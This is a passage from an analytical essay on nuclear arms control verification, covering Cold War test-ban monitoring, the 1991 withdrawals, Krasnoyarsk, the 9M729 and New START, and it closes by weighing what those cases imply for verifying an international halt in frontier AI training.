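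Robinson was probably right. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, the CORRTEX readings were 11 and 16 percent too high, well within the method's stated accuracy. But for years Washington had cited Soviet tests with similar readings as likely violations. The result is weaker evidence that seismology was the better method, because it comes from one test and TASS had an incentive to publicise a seismic figure that matched the plan.

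Seismologists also recorded the Soviet explosion. In *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) used four stations within about 750 kilometres to estimate a yield of 118 kilotons. They applied a formula from Nevada to Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust and so avoid the hot, deeper rock that biased the older American estimates.

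Outsiders could not easily judge how well this figure agreed with the measurements at the site, because in July 1990 the Bush administration was still keeping the official results of both tests secret. Cochran told the Senate intelligence committee that Moscow did not object to releasing them. He also testified that Lg waves could measure Soviet yields to within about 15 percent, citing ten explosions. Six of those ten yields were secret, so the public could not check the claim. Four others, from explosions at the disputed site, had appeared in a Soviet journal. Van der Vink and Paine compared this small sample with Lg waves recorded in Norway, and all four yields agreed to within 30 percent, about the accuracy that officials attributed to CORRTEX.

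### A limit and not a ban

CORRTEX could not verify a complete test ban. So by accepting it, Moscow was helping to verify a treaty that let both countries keep testing, even though Gorbachev had asked the United States to stop.

On 1 June 1990 he and Bush signed new verification protocols for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, which set the same limit for single explosions used in work such as excavation. The protocols partly met the Soviet preference for seismic methods. According to Cochran, they gave seismic and on-site measurements equal weight and named three Soviet seismic stations, at Arti, Obninsk and Novosibirsk, for American use. Cochran estimated that the whole network of stations American and Soviet scientists were building in the Soviet Union would cost less in a year than a single CORRTEX measurement there.

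By then, the 150-kiloton limit constrained the two arsenals very little. It had taken effect only in 1976, almost two years after signing, so both countries had time to test larger warheads. The director of the Livermore laboratory told senators in 1987 that the United States had used this period to get the data it needed for the warheads of the MX and Trident II missiles. He assumed the Soviet Union had done the same.

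The Senate consented to both treaties unanimously on 25 September 1990. Its leaders had agreed beforehand to allow no amendments, and the accompanying resolution supported both continued weapons testing and talks on an eventual ban. The Bush administration said it would need to see the treaties in operation for an unspecified period before considering any further limits.

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect. American teams therefore never used CORRTEX on a Soviet test under the protocol, which had taken years to negotiate, but the seismic stations kept recording.

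### Four explanations

Historians and participants have credited this change to the scientists, to Gorbachev, to the Soviet economy and to American pressure. If any of these was the main cause, it should explain both when the agreements came and what they contained.

| Explanation | When agreements should come | What they should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists set the precedent | After the private projects had shown results | Methods the scientists had demonstrated, mainly seismic ones |
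| Gorbachev had new aims | Soon after he took office in March 1985 | Openness in many fields, and a test ban |
| The Soviet economy was failing | As money ran short | Cuts in the most expensive forces |
| Washington applied pressure | After American threats or refusals | Whatever Washington had demanded |

Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, makes the best-known case for the scientists, arguing that networks of people across borders changed the security policies of both governments. The book's reviewer in Physics Today found the argument powerful and noted that officials in both countries tended to dismiss such scientists as amateurs. Three of the participants, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), make a similar claim for their own work in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. They write that they and many others helped bring about the huge cuts in nuclear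 weapons that followed, though they are naturally inclined to think their efforts mattered.

The scientists had unusual access to Gorbachev. Velikhov accompanied him to Britain in December 1984 and then became a close adviser. In July 1986, Velikhov brought foreign scientists to Moscow for a conference that included a session with Gorbachev. According to von Hippel's memoir, *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), Velikhov wanted to show Soviet leaders that the world was paying attention to their moratorium. The American seismologists brought their first recordings from Kazakhstan, which showed earthquakes and no nuclear tests. Gorbachev extended the moratorium the following month, although nobody can tell how much the conference influenced him.

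The best evidence for the scientists' influence is the choice of station sites. When the teams began moving the Kazakh stations in 1988, the new sites included Arti and Obninsk. Two years later, the two governments named both places in the treaty protocol, adopting sites where the scientists' instruments already worked.

The rest of the agreement is harder to credit to the scientists. CORRTEX came from the American weapons laboratories, and Reagan had offered it to Gorbachev in March 1986, two months before the NRDC signed its agreement. The scientists had done no comparable work on military exercises, so their stations are unlikely to explain the Stockholm agreement. Moscow had also accepted similar measures before. The 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions allowed on-site measurement, by methods similar to CORRTEX, of group explosions with a planned total above 150 kilotons. Brezhnev's government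 later accepted the proposed American station at Obninsk.

The scientists may also have influenced Washington in a way they did not intend. The Kazakh stations helped the test ban's supporters win a House vote in August 1986, which gave the administration more reason to show its own progress through CORRTEX. Some officials valued CORRTEX as a way to put off a ban. Reagan had made his offer before the vote, so pressure from Congress cannot explain where the idea came from, though it could help explain why the administration persisted with it.

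Gorbachev's new aims fit the timing best. Within three years of taking office, he had accepted inspections of Soviet troops, missiles and nuclear tests. These three fields had different negotiators and technical problems, so a common cause at the top is more plausible than a separate cause in each. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, both the Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests. The Kazakh recordings mostly confirmed what seismologists already believed, so they are unlikely to have persuaded these ministries, but Gorbachev could overrule them.

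Amramina and Pilipenko also see the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 as a turning point, because it made Gorbachev's warnings about nuclear danger more believable abroad. The disaster happened a month before the NRDC agreement and five months before the Stockholm agreement, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the scientists.

Gorbachev had asked for a test ban, so his aims do not explain why he got reciprocal verification. A Soviet foreign ministry official gave Paine one reason in a November 1990 interview. After the moratorium failed to move Washington, he said, the main Soviet concern in the test talks was "not to offend" the Reagan and Bush administrations, because Moscow wanted agreements on strategic weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. This is the account of one unnamed official speaking to a campaigner for a test ban, but it fits the result. Van der Vink and Paine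 speculate that Soviet weapons designers also welcomed CORRTEX as a distraction from pressure at home to stop testing.

The Soviet economy helps explain why Gorbachev wanted those larger agreements. World oil prices collapsed in 1986, which cut the country's export earnings, and missiles and armies in Europe were expensive. But verifying a limit of 150 kilotons saved the Soviet Union almost nothing, since testing continued and inspections added costs. Weakness also doesn't reliably make a government more open. In the early 1960s, Nikita Khrushchev refused inspectors partly to hide how weak his forces were. Even with a financial reason to seek agreements, Gorbachev still had to decide that the West would not exploit what it saw.

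American pressure explains the content of the agreement better than anything else. Washington had refused to ratify the treaty without better measurements, asked for CORRTEX and declined to discuss a ban, and it got its way on all three points. Pressure explains the timing less well. American negotiators had been demanding inspections on Soviet soil since the 1950s, and the arms build-up of Reagan's first term had produced no such agreement by the time Gorbachev took office.

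Reagan's planned missile defence put less pressure on Moscow than people sometimes suppose. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, led several studies that advised against copying it and recommended cheaper countermeasures that could defeat an American system. Soviet leaders may still have feared the project, but they had an option besides giving in or entering a ruinous race in space.

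Gorbachev's decisions therefore led the Soviet Union to open up, while American aims determined which kinds of openness Washington would reciprocate. The scientists gave the two governments some working stations and showed that Americans could operate them on Soviet soil. This was probably not enough to produce an agreement that Washington did not already want.

### The warhead on the *Slava*

Cochran and Velikhov unintentionally tested that in July 1989, when they used the same approach on a weapon the US Navy wanted to keep. Nuclear cruise missiles launched from American ships near Europe could reach Moscow, and Soviet negotiators wanted to limit them. American negotiators answered that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one without inspections that revealed too much. At the December 1987 summit, the United States reluctantly agreed to joint experiments on the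 problem, but by the autumn of 1989 it had done nothing about them, according to *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* (Cochran, 1989).

On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy anchored the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta with a single nuclear-armed missile in one of its 16 launch tubes. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran 2011) describes how Cochran's American team held a germanium detector, which identifies radioactive materials by the energy of their gamma rays, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. A KGB officer enforced a ten-minute limit, but the team collected about 24 minutes of data by calling some of their recordings "calibration". They found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential materials of a nuclear weapon. Soviet scientists in helicopters detected the warhead's neutrons from about 70 metres away.

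The experiment also showed how a navy could cheat. It could hide a warhead from the detectors by shielding it or storing it near a ship's reactor, or it could leave the warhead on shore until a crisis. Cochran proposed combining detectors with seals on the missile canisters and checks at ports.

Yuli Khariton, who directed a Soviet weapons laboratory, objected strenuously to providing the warhead, but he later told von Hippel that Gorbachev had ordered it anyway. Khariton had some reason to worry. The American team thought such a short measurement at one spot would not reveal the design, but Russian weapons laboratories later disagreed. Cochran was told that scientists at Livermore had worked out the general type of warhead by comparing the data with American designs. Cochran did not think this harmed Soviet security.

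The US Navy had opposed the exercise from the start. At a State Department briefing in June, officials told Cochran's group that the exercise would set a precedent for Soviet inspectors to board American warships. Such visits might reveal how American warheads worked and would undermine the Navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons. That policy mattered in foreign ports where nuclear weapons were unpopular. Naval representatives also argued that the measurements would be meaningless because warheads were easy to hide. The Navy did not open a ship of its own afterwards.

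After talking to the chief Soviet arms negotiator, Cochran wrote to General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with a more modest proposal that both navies store the short-range nuclear weapons from their surface ships on land. Powell turned this down in December 1989, writing that it did not suit the way the Navy operated and that reloading the weapons in a crisis could alarm the other side. He added that nobody had found an effective way to verify such an arrangement, so the United States preferred non-binding declarations. Washington's failure to carry out the experiments it had promised two years earlier weakened this last objection. The 1991 treaty on strategic weapons left these missiles out, and each government simply declared how many it planned to deploy.

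Bush ordered the short-range nuclear weapons off American ships on 27 September 1991, and Gorbachev announced a similar step eight days later. The withdrawals were close to what Cochran had proposed, but neither navy admitted inspectors, and Cochran regretted the lack of verification.

In 1989 the scientists were the same as in 1986, Gorbachev was still in power, and the Soviet economy was in worse shape, but reciprocal verification did not follow. This suggests that none of these factors was enough to produce it. The difference was that the U.S. government wanted to measure Soviet nuclear tests but did not want limits on its own naval missiles. The comparison is imperfect, because letting Soviet inspectors aboard a U.S. warship would also have exposed more than letting them watch a test in Nevada.

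The Navy may have been protecting less than it thought. Some months after the experiment, staff at Velikhov's institute told Cochran that their helicopters had already flown past American warships. They said they could count the unshielded warheads on deck to within one, and they showed him close-range photographs of American sailors.

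## What happens when the rival cannot check

In 1991, neither navy let the other confirm that it had moved its short-range nuclear weapons ashore, but both governments went ahead with the withdrawals. Other attempts at restraint or openness without independent checks have gone much worse. In the five cases below, one state gave something up or displayed something, and its rival could not measure the part that mattered most.

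| Case | What one side gave up | What the rival could see | Who chose what it saw | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | A whole class of weapons | Public closures, but not what every laboratory was doing | The United States | Signed a ban and secretly enlarged its own programme |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1987 | Secrecy about one building | The unfinished interior | The Soviet hosts, though satellites had already seen the outside | Kept its charge of a treaty breach |
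| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Thousands of warheads | Some of the withdrawals, but not the destruction of warheads | Neither side fully, because satellites saw part of it | Announced similar cuts within eight days |
| 9M729 missile, 2019 | Secrecy about a launcher and a canister | The outside of both | Russia | Stayed away and left the treaty |
| New START limits, 2025 | Freedom to exceed the limits for a year | Missiles and bombers, but not the number of warheads on each missile | Neither side fully, because satellites saw part of it | Gave no formal answer, then turned the offer down |

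### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. He also supported a British draft treaty to ban the weapons. The US programme was advanced. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes the Army Chemical Corps' research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and its open-air tests at Dugway Proving Ground. Over the next few years the government destroyed its stocks and turned part of Fort Detrick over to cancer research. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little to an arsenal that already included nuclear weapons, so he could end a large programme with little loss of security.

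In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but has no inspections. At about the same time, Soviet leaders secretly set up a larger biological weapons programme than the one they already had. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and the start of the new programme to about 1972. Soviet scientists had worked with germs found in nature since the late 1920s, and they now used genetic engineering to make strains better suited to war. The work on weapons against people was code-named Ferment, and the work on weapons against animals and plants was code-named Ekology. Biopreparat, the programme's civilian branch, did much of the work.

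Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director until 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. The historian Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general secretly working for the United States, had passed Moscow false information that a clandestine American programme had continued after the renunciation.

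Alibek's account is good evidence of what people inside the programme thought, but weaker evidence of why it existed. He joined only in the mid-1970s, and Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about decisions at the top. The Soviet documents are still classified, and the officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was meant for attack. Zilinskas explains the programme in large part by domestic causes. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists who wanted genetic engineering found they could get it by promising the military new weapons, an incentive they would have had whatever Nixon did.

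A Soviet planner had a reason to build biological weapons whether or not he believed Nixon. If the Americans were lying, the Soviet Union needed to keep up, and if they were telling the truth, it could be the only side with the weapons. One-sided American openness, such as admitting Soviet inspectors to Fort Detrick, might have removed the fear of falling behind. The temptation to gain an advantage would have remained, because only American inspectors in Soviet laboratories could have made cheating risky.

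The Soviet Union eventually published some information about its laboratories, after the members of the convention agreed in 1986 to exchange details of their high-security biological facilities. In *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1987) called the declaration unprecedented and welcome, but told Congress that the offensive programme continued. He relied partly on a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which American officials blamed on an accident at a weapons facility and Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Moscow had chosen which laboratories to declare and how to describe them, so its list could have looked much the same whether or not it was cheating.

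Reagan was right about the Soviet programme. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had broken the convention and ordered an end to it, though senior officials under Putin have gone back to describing it as purely defensive. Alibek changed his mind about the Americans in December 1991, when he toured several former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. The visit came 22 years after the United States renounced biological weapons, and it was the first time someone in his position had been able to look. He wrote that what he saw convinced him that the United States really had stopped.

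### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

Bush announced on television on 27 September 1991 that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells, about 1,300, and all its warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, about 850. The navy would remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based aircraft, destroy many of the weapons and store the rest. Bush also took American bombers off alert, along with 450 long-range missiles already due for retirement, and cancelled several new weapons. He kept the nuclear bombs that American aircraft carried in Europe.

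According to Koch, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, the only parts of Bush's initiative that required Soviet reciprocity were proposals for talks and for a formal agreement, which became the START II treaty on long-range weapons. Bush wrote to allied leaders on the day of the speech and telephoned several of them, as well as Gorbachev and Yeltsin. He asked for their reactions, but they had only hours to respond.

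Gorbachev answered on 5 October. He promised to destroy all Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to take short-range nuclear weapons off surface ships and general-purpose submarines. Warheads for air-defence missiles would go into central storage, and some would be destroyed. He took 503 long-range missiles off alert and said the Soviet Union would cut its long-range forces to 5,000 warheads, below the 6,000 allowed under the START treaty signed that July. He also went beyond Bush's list by announcing a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

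The National Security Archive (2016), which collected declassified documents on the exchange, found that Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Bush could therefore be fairly confident that Gorbachev would respond favourably, even though he had hardly consulted anyone.

Neither government arranged any inspections. Satellites could detect some of the movements, and host countries knew when the weapons left. But a warhead fits in a lorry, and satellite images can't show whether it is being stored for destruction or for use. The United States finished dismantling its nuclear artillery shells only in 2003, without Russian inspectors present.

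Washington also did not know how many short-range weapons the Soviet Union had at the start. Estimates in 1991 ran from about 12,000 warheads to almost 22,000. In January 1992 Yeltsin renewed Gorbachev's pledges and stated several of the cuts as fractions, including half of the air-defence warheads and a third of those for ships and submarines. A fraction is hard to check without a starting figure, since half of 12,000 is 6,000 and half of 22,000 is 11,000. An American analyst who later estimated that 8,000 warheads remained could not tell whether Moscow had cut more or less than it promised.

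Russia quickly completed the most urgent part, bringing the short-range warheads back from the other former Soviet republics by May 1992. But in October 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments, especially on weapons for ground forces. The Russian foreign ministry rejected the charge and described the 1991 pledges as acts of goodwill, not obligations. Both positions had some basis. Gorbachev and Yeltsin had made definite public promises, but neither had signed anything or agreed on how to judge compliance.

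### The congressmen at Krasnoyarsk

Four years before the withdrawals, the Soviet Union let outsiders into a secret radar site to answer an accusation that it was violating the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. Because a large radar could guide such a defence, the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union was building this one deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, and it faced inward across Soviet land. Soviet officials said it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty would have permitted.

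On 5 September 1987 three Democratic congressmen, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, spent four hours at the Soviet radar site. The trip had grown out of contacts between Soviet scientists and the NRDC. Thomas Cochran went along, as did Christopher Paine, then on the staff of Senator Edward Kennedy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), the visitors saw several floors of the receiver building and two floors of the transmitter building. They took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete.

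The delegation found a badly built radar at least two years from completion. Its walls lacked the reinforcement against a nuclear blast that a radar meant to direct a battle would need. The delegation concluded that the site did not violate the treaty "at this time" and urged the administration to let Soviet experts visit similar American installations.

The State Department welcomed the visit as a small step towards openness but did not change its view. Charles Redman, its spokesman, said such tours were no substitute for effective verification, and warned that Moscow was seeking publicity before a meeting of foreign ministers the following week. In December Reagan told Congress that the delegation's observations "in no way change" the finding that the radar was designed to detect and track ballistic missiles. Congress largely agreed with him. The House had voted 416 to 0 in May to recognise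 the radar as a violation.

The administration had the better argument, because the visitors had mostly examined things that were not in dispute. The charge rested on the radar's location and orientation, which satellites had already established. The thin walls were evidence that the radar was not meant to direct a defence during a nuclear war, but they made it no less suitable for early warning, and an early-warning radar at that location broke the treaty.

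Before they issued the invitation, Soviet officials knew that the radar violated the treaty. Hoffman found a December 1986 memorandum in which Vitaly Katayev, who worked on weapons policy for the Central Committee, acknowledged the violation. Six months earlier, the CIA had worked out that the radar closed a gap in the Soviet warning system and that the builders had put it in the wrong place to save money and to be near transport. The CIA's account contradicted both the more alarming American claims about a nationwide missile defence and the Soviet story about satellites.

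In October 1987 Gorbachev told Shultz that construction of the radar would stop for a year, another promise that Washington could not easily check. Reagan pointed out in a report to Congress that the remaining work was indoors, so nobody outside could tell whether it had stopped. Shultz said that only dismantling the radar would do. In November the senior Soviet officials responsible for arms policy recommended that Moscow keep seeking American concessions in return for action on the radar.

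The United States refused to conclude a treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union dismantled its Krasnoyarsk radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament in 1989 that the radar was an open violation of the ABM Treaty. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman calls a similar claim in the speech dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the recommendation of November 1987.

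Hoffman attributes the admission to the openness that Velikhov had promoted. The visit made the Soviet story harder to maintain, and it must have weakened the officials in Moscow who thought such sites had to stay closed. But American pressure explains the outcome at least as well, since Washington had demanded dismantlement from the beginning and had made it a condition of a treaty that Gorbachev wanted.

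### The missile canister at Patriot Park

Russia was also answering an accusation when it displayed the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, on 23 January 2019. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of breaking the INF Treaty, whose ban on such missiles began at a range of 500 kilometres. By the end of 2018 the United States was threatening to leave the treaty, and The Moscow Times' *Russia, in Effort to Defuse U.S. Nuclear Dispute, Displays New Missile* (2019) described the display as Russia's latest attempt to prevent its withdrawal.

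The event took place at Patriot Park, a military exhibition centre outside Moscow. Officers showed foreign attachés and journalists a launcher and the container the missile is carried in and fired from. Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky said the 9M729 was 530 millimetres longer than the older 9M728, which Washington accepted as legal, and that its launcher held four missiles, two more than the older one, according to the Russian news agency TASS. He put the maximum range at 480 kilometres, just inside the limit. The defence ministry said it had invited attachés from the United States, Britain, France and Germany and officials from NATO and the European Union, and that all had declined, the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported.

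They would not have learned much by going. A cruise missile's range depends on its weight, its engine and how much fuel it carries, and none of these is visible from outside a closed container. Matveyevsky attributed the extra 53 centimetres to a larger warhead and better guidance, but if the missile is about half a metre across, that space could instead hold roughly 100 litres of fuel. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, had said a week earlier that seeing the missile would not confirm how far it could fly.

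The American evidence came from flight tests. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, had said in November 2018 that Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. In his account, Russia designed the tests to make the mobile version look legal. To answer this charge, Russia would have had to release its test records or let American specialists measure the missile and its fuel tank. The treaty's own inspections had ended in 2001.

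Staying away was still a questionable choice. The invited governments had little to lose by attending, and their experts could have put these objections to Russian officers in front of the press. The governments may have feared that their presence would make the display look like a real inspection. On 1 February, nine days after the event, the United States announced that it would leave the treaty, and it left in August.

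Neither display was a costly signal, because a cheating government could have staged either one. The Soviet Union was in fact violating the treaty when it let the congressmen into Krasnoyarsk. A state that chooses what is inspected, when, and with which instruments can usually find something to show that does it no harm.

### Putin's offer to keep the New START limits

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was due to expire on 5 February 2026, and the two sides had already used the one extension it permitted. On 22 September 2025 Putin said that Russia would keep to the limits for another year if the United States acted "in a similar spirit". *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* (Liang, 2025) reports that he did not ask for a signed agreement or even an American announcement, but said that the arrangement would fail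 if Washington upset the balance, for example by preparing to put missile interceptors in space.

Telegraph.ng's *Russia offers to extend nuclear arms limits with US by one year* noted that the offer did not include a return to inspections. Satellites could have monitored the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers fairly well, but they cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. If Russia added one warhead to each of 100 missiles, its total would rise by more than 6 percent of the warhead limit, and satellite images would look the same. While the treaty was working, American inspectors could pick a missile at a Russian base and count its warheads. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections of all kinds a year.

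*Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, cites a US government assessment of January 2025 that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. The assessment's wording shows that, without inspections, the United States could no longer say with confidence whether Russia was over or under the limit.

The first American reactions were friendly. The White House press secretary said the proposal sounded "pretty good", and President Donald Trump called it a good idea. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that the United States should accept if Russia agreed to negotiate a successor and return at least partly to the treaty's provisions. But no formal answer came, and on the day the treaty expired Trump turned the offer down and called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty (Antonov, Trevelyan and Landay, 2026, *Trump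 rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*). He also described the old treaty as badly negotiated and "grossly violated" (DW, 2026).

U.S. officials raised objections that inspections alone would not have resolved. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, who wanted an agreement that covered China's growing arsenal and all Russian nuclear weapons. DiNanno called Russia's lead in short-range weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised in 1991 and 1992 to cut these weapons without counting them.

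Even an offer that nobody could fully check was arguably worth accepting. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators on New START, told senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if both abandoned the limits. If she was right, an informal cap that Russia respected would have restrained the country able to expand faster. The United States would also have been able to change course within a year.

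For a while Russia and the United States each kept to the limits voluntarily. On 11 February 2026 Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would observe them for as long as the United States did, and that he had reason to think Washington was in no hurry to exceed them. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. The Kremlin confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not. In August the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* (2026) cited a source who said that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives. By late September Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, was saying that talks on a replacement should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

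*Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that an American official said in April that Washington had given Russia and China detailed proposals of its own on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, but diplomats could not confirm that anything existed in writing. On 19 November the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). However, Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it would negotiate.

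### Why 1991 drew a real answer

Neither the size of the sacrifice nor its visibility distinguishes 1991 from the failures. Nixon abolished an entire class of American weapons, and the Soviet Union responded by building more of them. Satellites could monitor Putin's offer at least as well as they could track artillery shells leaving Germany.

A better explanation is that in 1991 each government wanted to make its cuts regardless of what the other did. In August hardliners in Moscow had briefly overthrown Gorbachev, and the Soviet republics were breaking away with thousands of small nuclear weapons on their territory. Gorbachev needed an acceptable reason to bring those weapons back to Russia. Bush wanted them under firm control and had little use for many of America's own. With Germany reunited and the Warsaw Pact dissolved, American short-range missiles could reach only allies and former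 enemies.

That left very little for either side to verify. By the earlier inequality, a receiver whose possible loss is a tenth of its possible gain needs to be just over 9 percent sure of its rival. A Soviet officer who hid a few hundred artillery shells in 1992 would not have endangered the United States much, because both countries still had thousands of long-range warheads to deter an attack.

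Nixon's decision also made sense for the United States whatever Moscow did, so this condition has to hold for the receiver as well as for the side that moves first. Soviet leaders in the early 1970s wanted biological weapons, or at least were willing to fund them, and a ban without inspectors let them sign it while building the weapons. In 2025 Trump wanted a treaty that covered China and short-range weapons, which Putin had not offered. The host at Krasnoyarsk and Patriot Park was trying to refute a charge of cheating, which depended on the rival being able to check.

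Waiting for inspectors in 1991 would also have been risky. The START treaty, with its detailed inspection rules, had taken nine years to negotiate. The Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Bush's speech, and by then the warheads were already on their way back to Russia.

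## Which conditions of the nuclear cases hold for AI

Developers train a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, by running thousands of specialised chips together for months. They can then use the same chips to run the finished model for customers, which is called inference. A halt in frontier training would forbid training runs above an agreed number of arithmetic operations, but developers could still train smaller models and run existing ones. Such a halt would resemble the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests more than Gorbachev's complete halt, because someone would have to determine how large each run was.

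The table compares a halt in nuclear tests with a halt in frontier training on five conditions that mattered in the nuclear cases.

| Condition | Nuclear test halt | Halt in frontier AI training | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach sends out a signal that others can measure | Yes, seismic waves cross borders without anyone's permission | Large data centres are visible and use a lot of power, but neither fact shows what the chips are computing | Only in part |
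| Allowed and forbidden work look different | Usually, although small tests can resemble earthquakes or quarry blasts | The same chips train models and run them | Mostly not |
| Access gives little else away | Yes for seismometers 200 kilometres from the test site, less so for instruments beside the bomb | Records of chip use can reveal trade secrets and military work | Not with present methods |
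| A breach pays off slowly | Yes, a new warhead takes years to develop and deploy | A finished model is useful at once and easy to copy, though training it takes months | Only during training |
| The restrained party is a state | Yes, governments own the weapons and the test sites | Companies do most of the training, in competition with one another | No, though rivals may not see the difference |

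### Signals and secrets

Satellites can find a large data centre, but it draws power whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that power readings and similar outside measurements would probably be a poor guide to what the chips were doing if a government was trying to deceive inspectors.

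Daley compares a training cluster with a missile silo and a fermenter. A silo is large, fixed and plainly military, while a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster of thousands of chips is about as hard to hide as a silo, but like a fermenter it has many legitimate uses.

Research that makes training more efficient is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the improvements behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the improvements needed less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, or about 10^21 operations in total. At a plausible rate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, eight chips would finish that many in under four days, drawing about as much power as a few ovens. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size. However, many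 ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group trying to advance the frontier would eventually need a bigger cluster, which would be easier to detect. The nearest nuclear equivalent is laboratory work on warhead design, which the test bans did not restrict.

Inspectors in a data centre would also learn much more than seismologists did in Kazakhstan. To check that a run had stayed below a limit, they might ask how many chips the site had, how they were connected and what data passed between them. According to Daley, the answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did national security work. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states refuse monitoring that reveals this much besides compliance.

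### Speed, and who is held back

One secret test in 1986 would have gained the Soviet Union little, since both superpowers already had thousands of warheads. Seismologists took three years to explain the suspicious seismic event of that August, and the delay did no great harm. A similar delay in investigating an AI model could make the finding useless, because the developer could have copied and deployed the model long before. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden training run after the model is finished still provides information, but too late to serve as a warning.

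AI is an easier case than nuclear testing in one respect, because a large training run takes weeks or months. Inspectors who noticed one in time might still get it stopped, whereas a nuclear test is over in an instant.

A company that offers a halt can also promise less than a state can. Gorbachev could stop all Soviet nuclear tests, but an AI company can stop only its own work, and its domestic competitors may carry on. Patell and Guest argue that rival governments may not care much about the distinction between states and companies. The US government has awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and could form closer ties with such companies. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat human champions at the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. If Beijing sees American companies this way, one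 company's halt would do little to reassure it unless Washington also restrained the others.

### Those who think the lessons carry over

Baker (2023) made an early case for optimism in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The study covered agreements against acquiring nuclear weapons, limits on the American and Soviet arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but only a few serious attempts at cheating are known, and undetected violations would not appear in the record.

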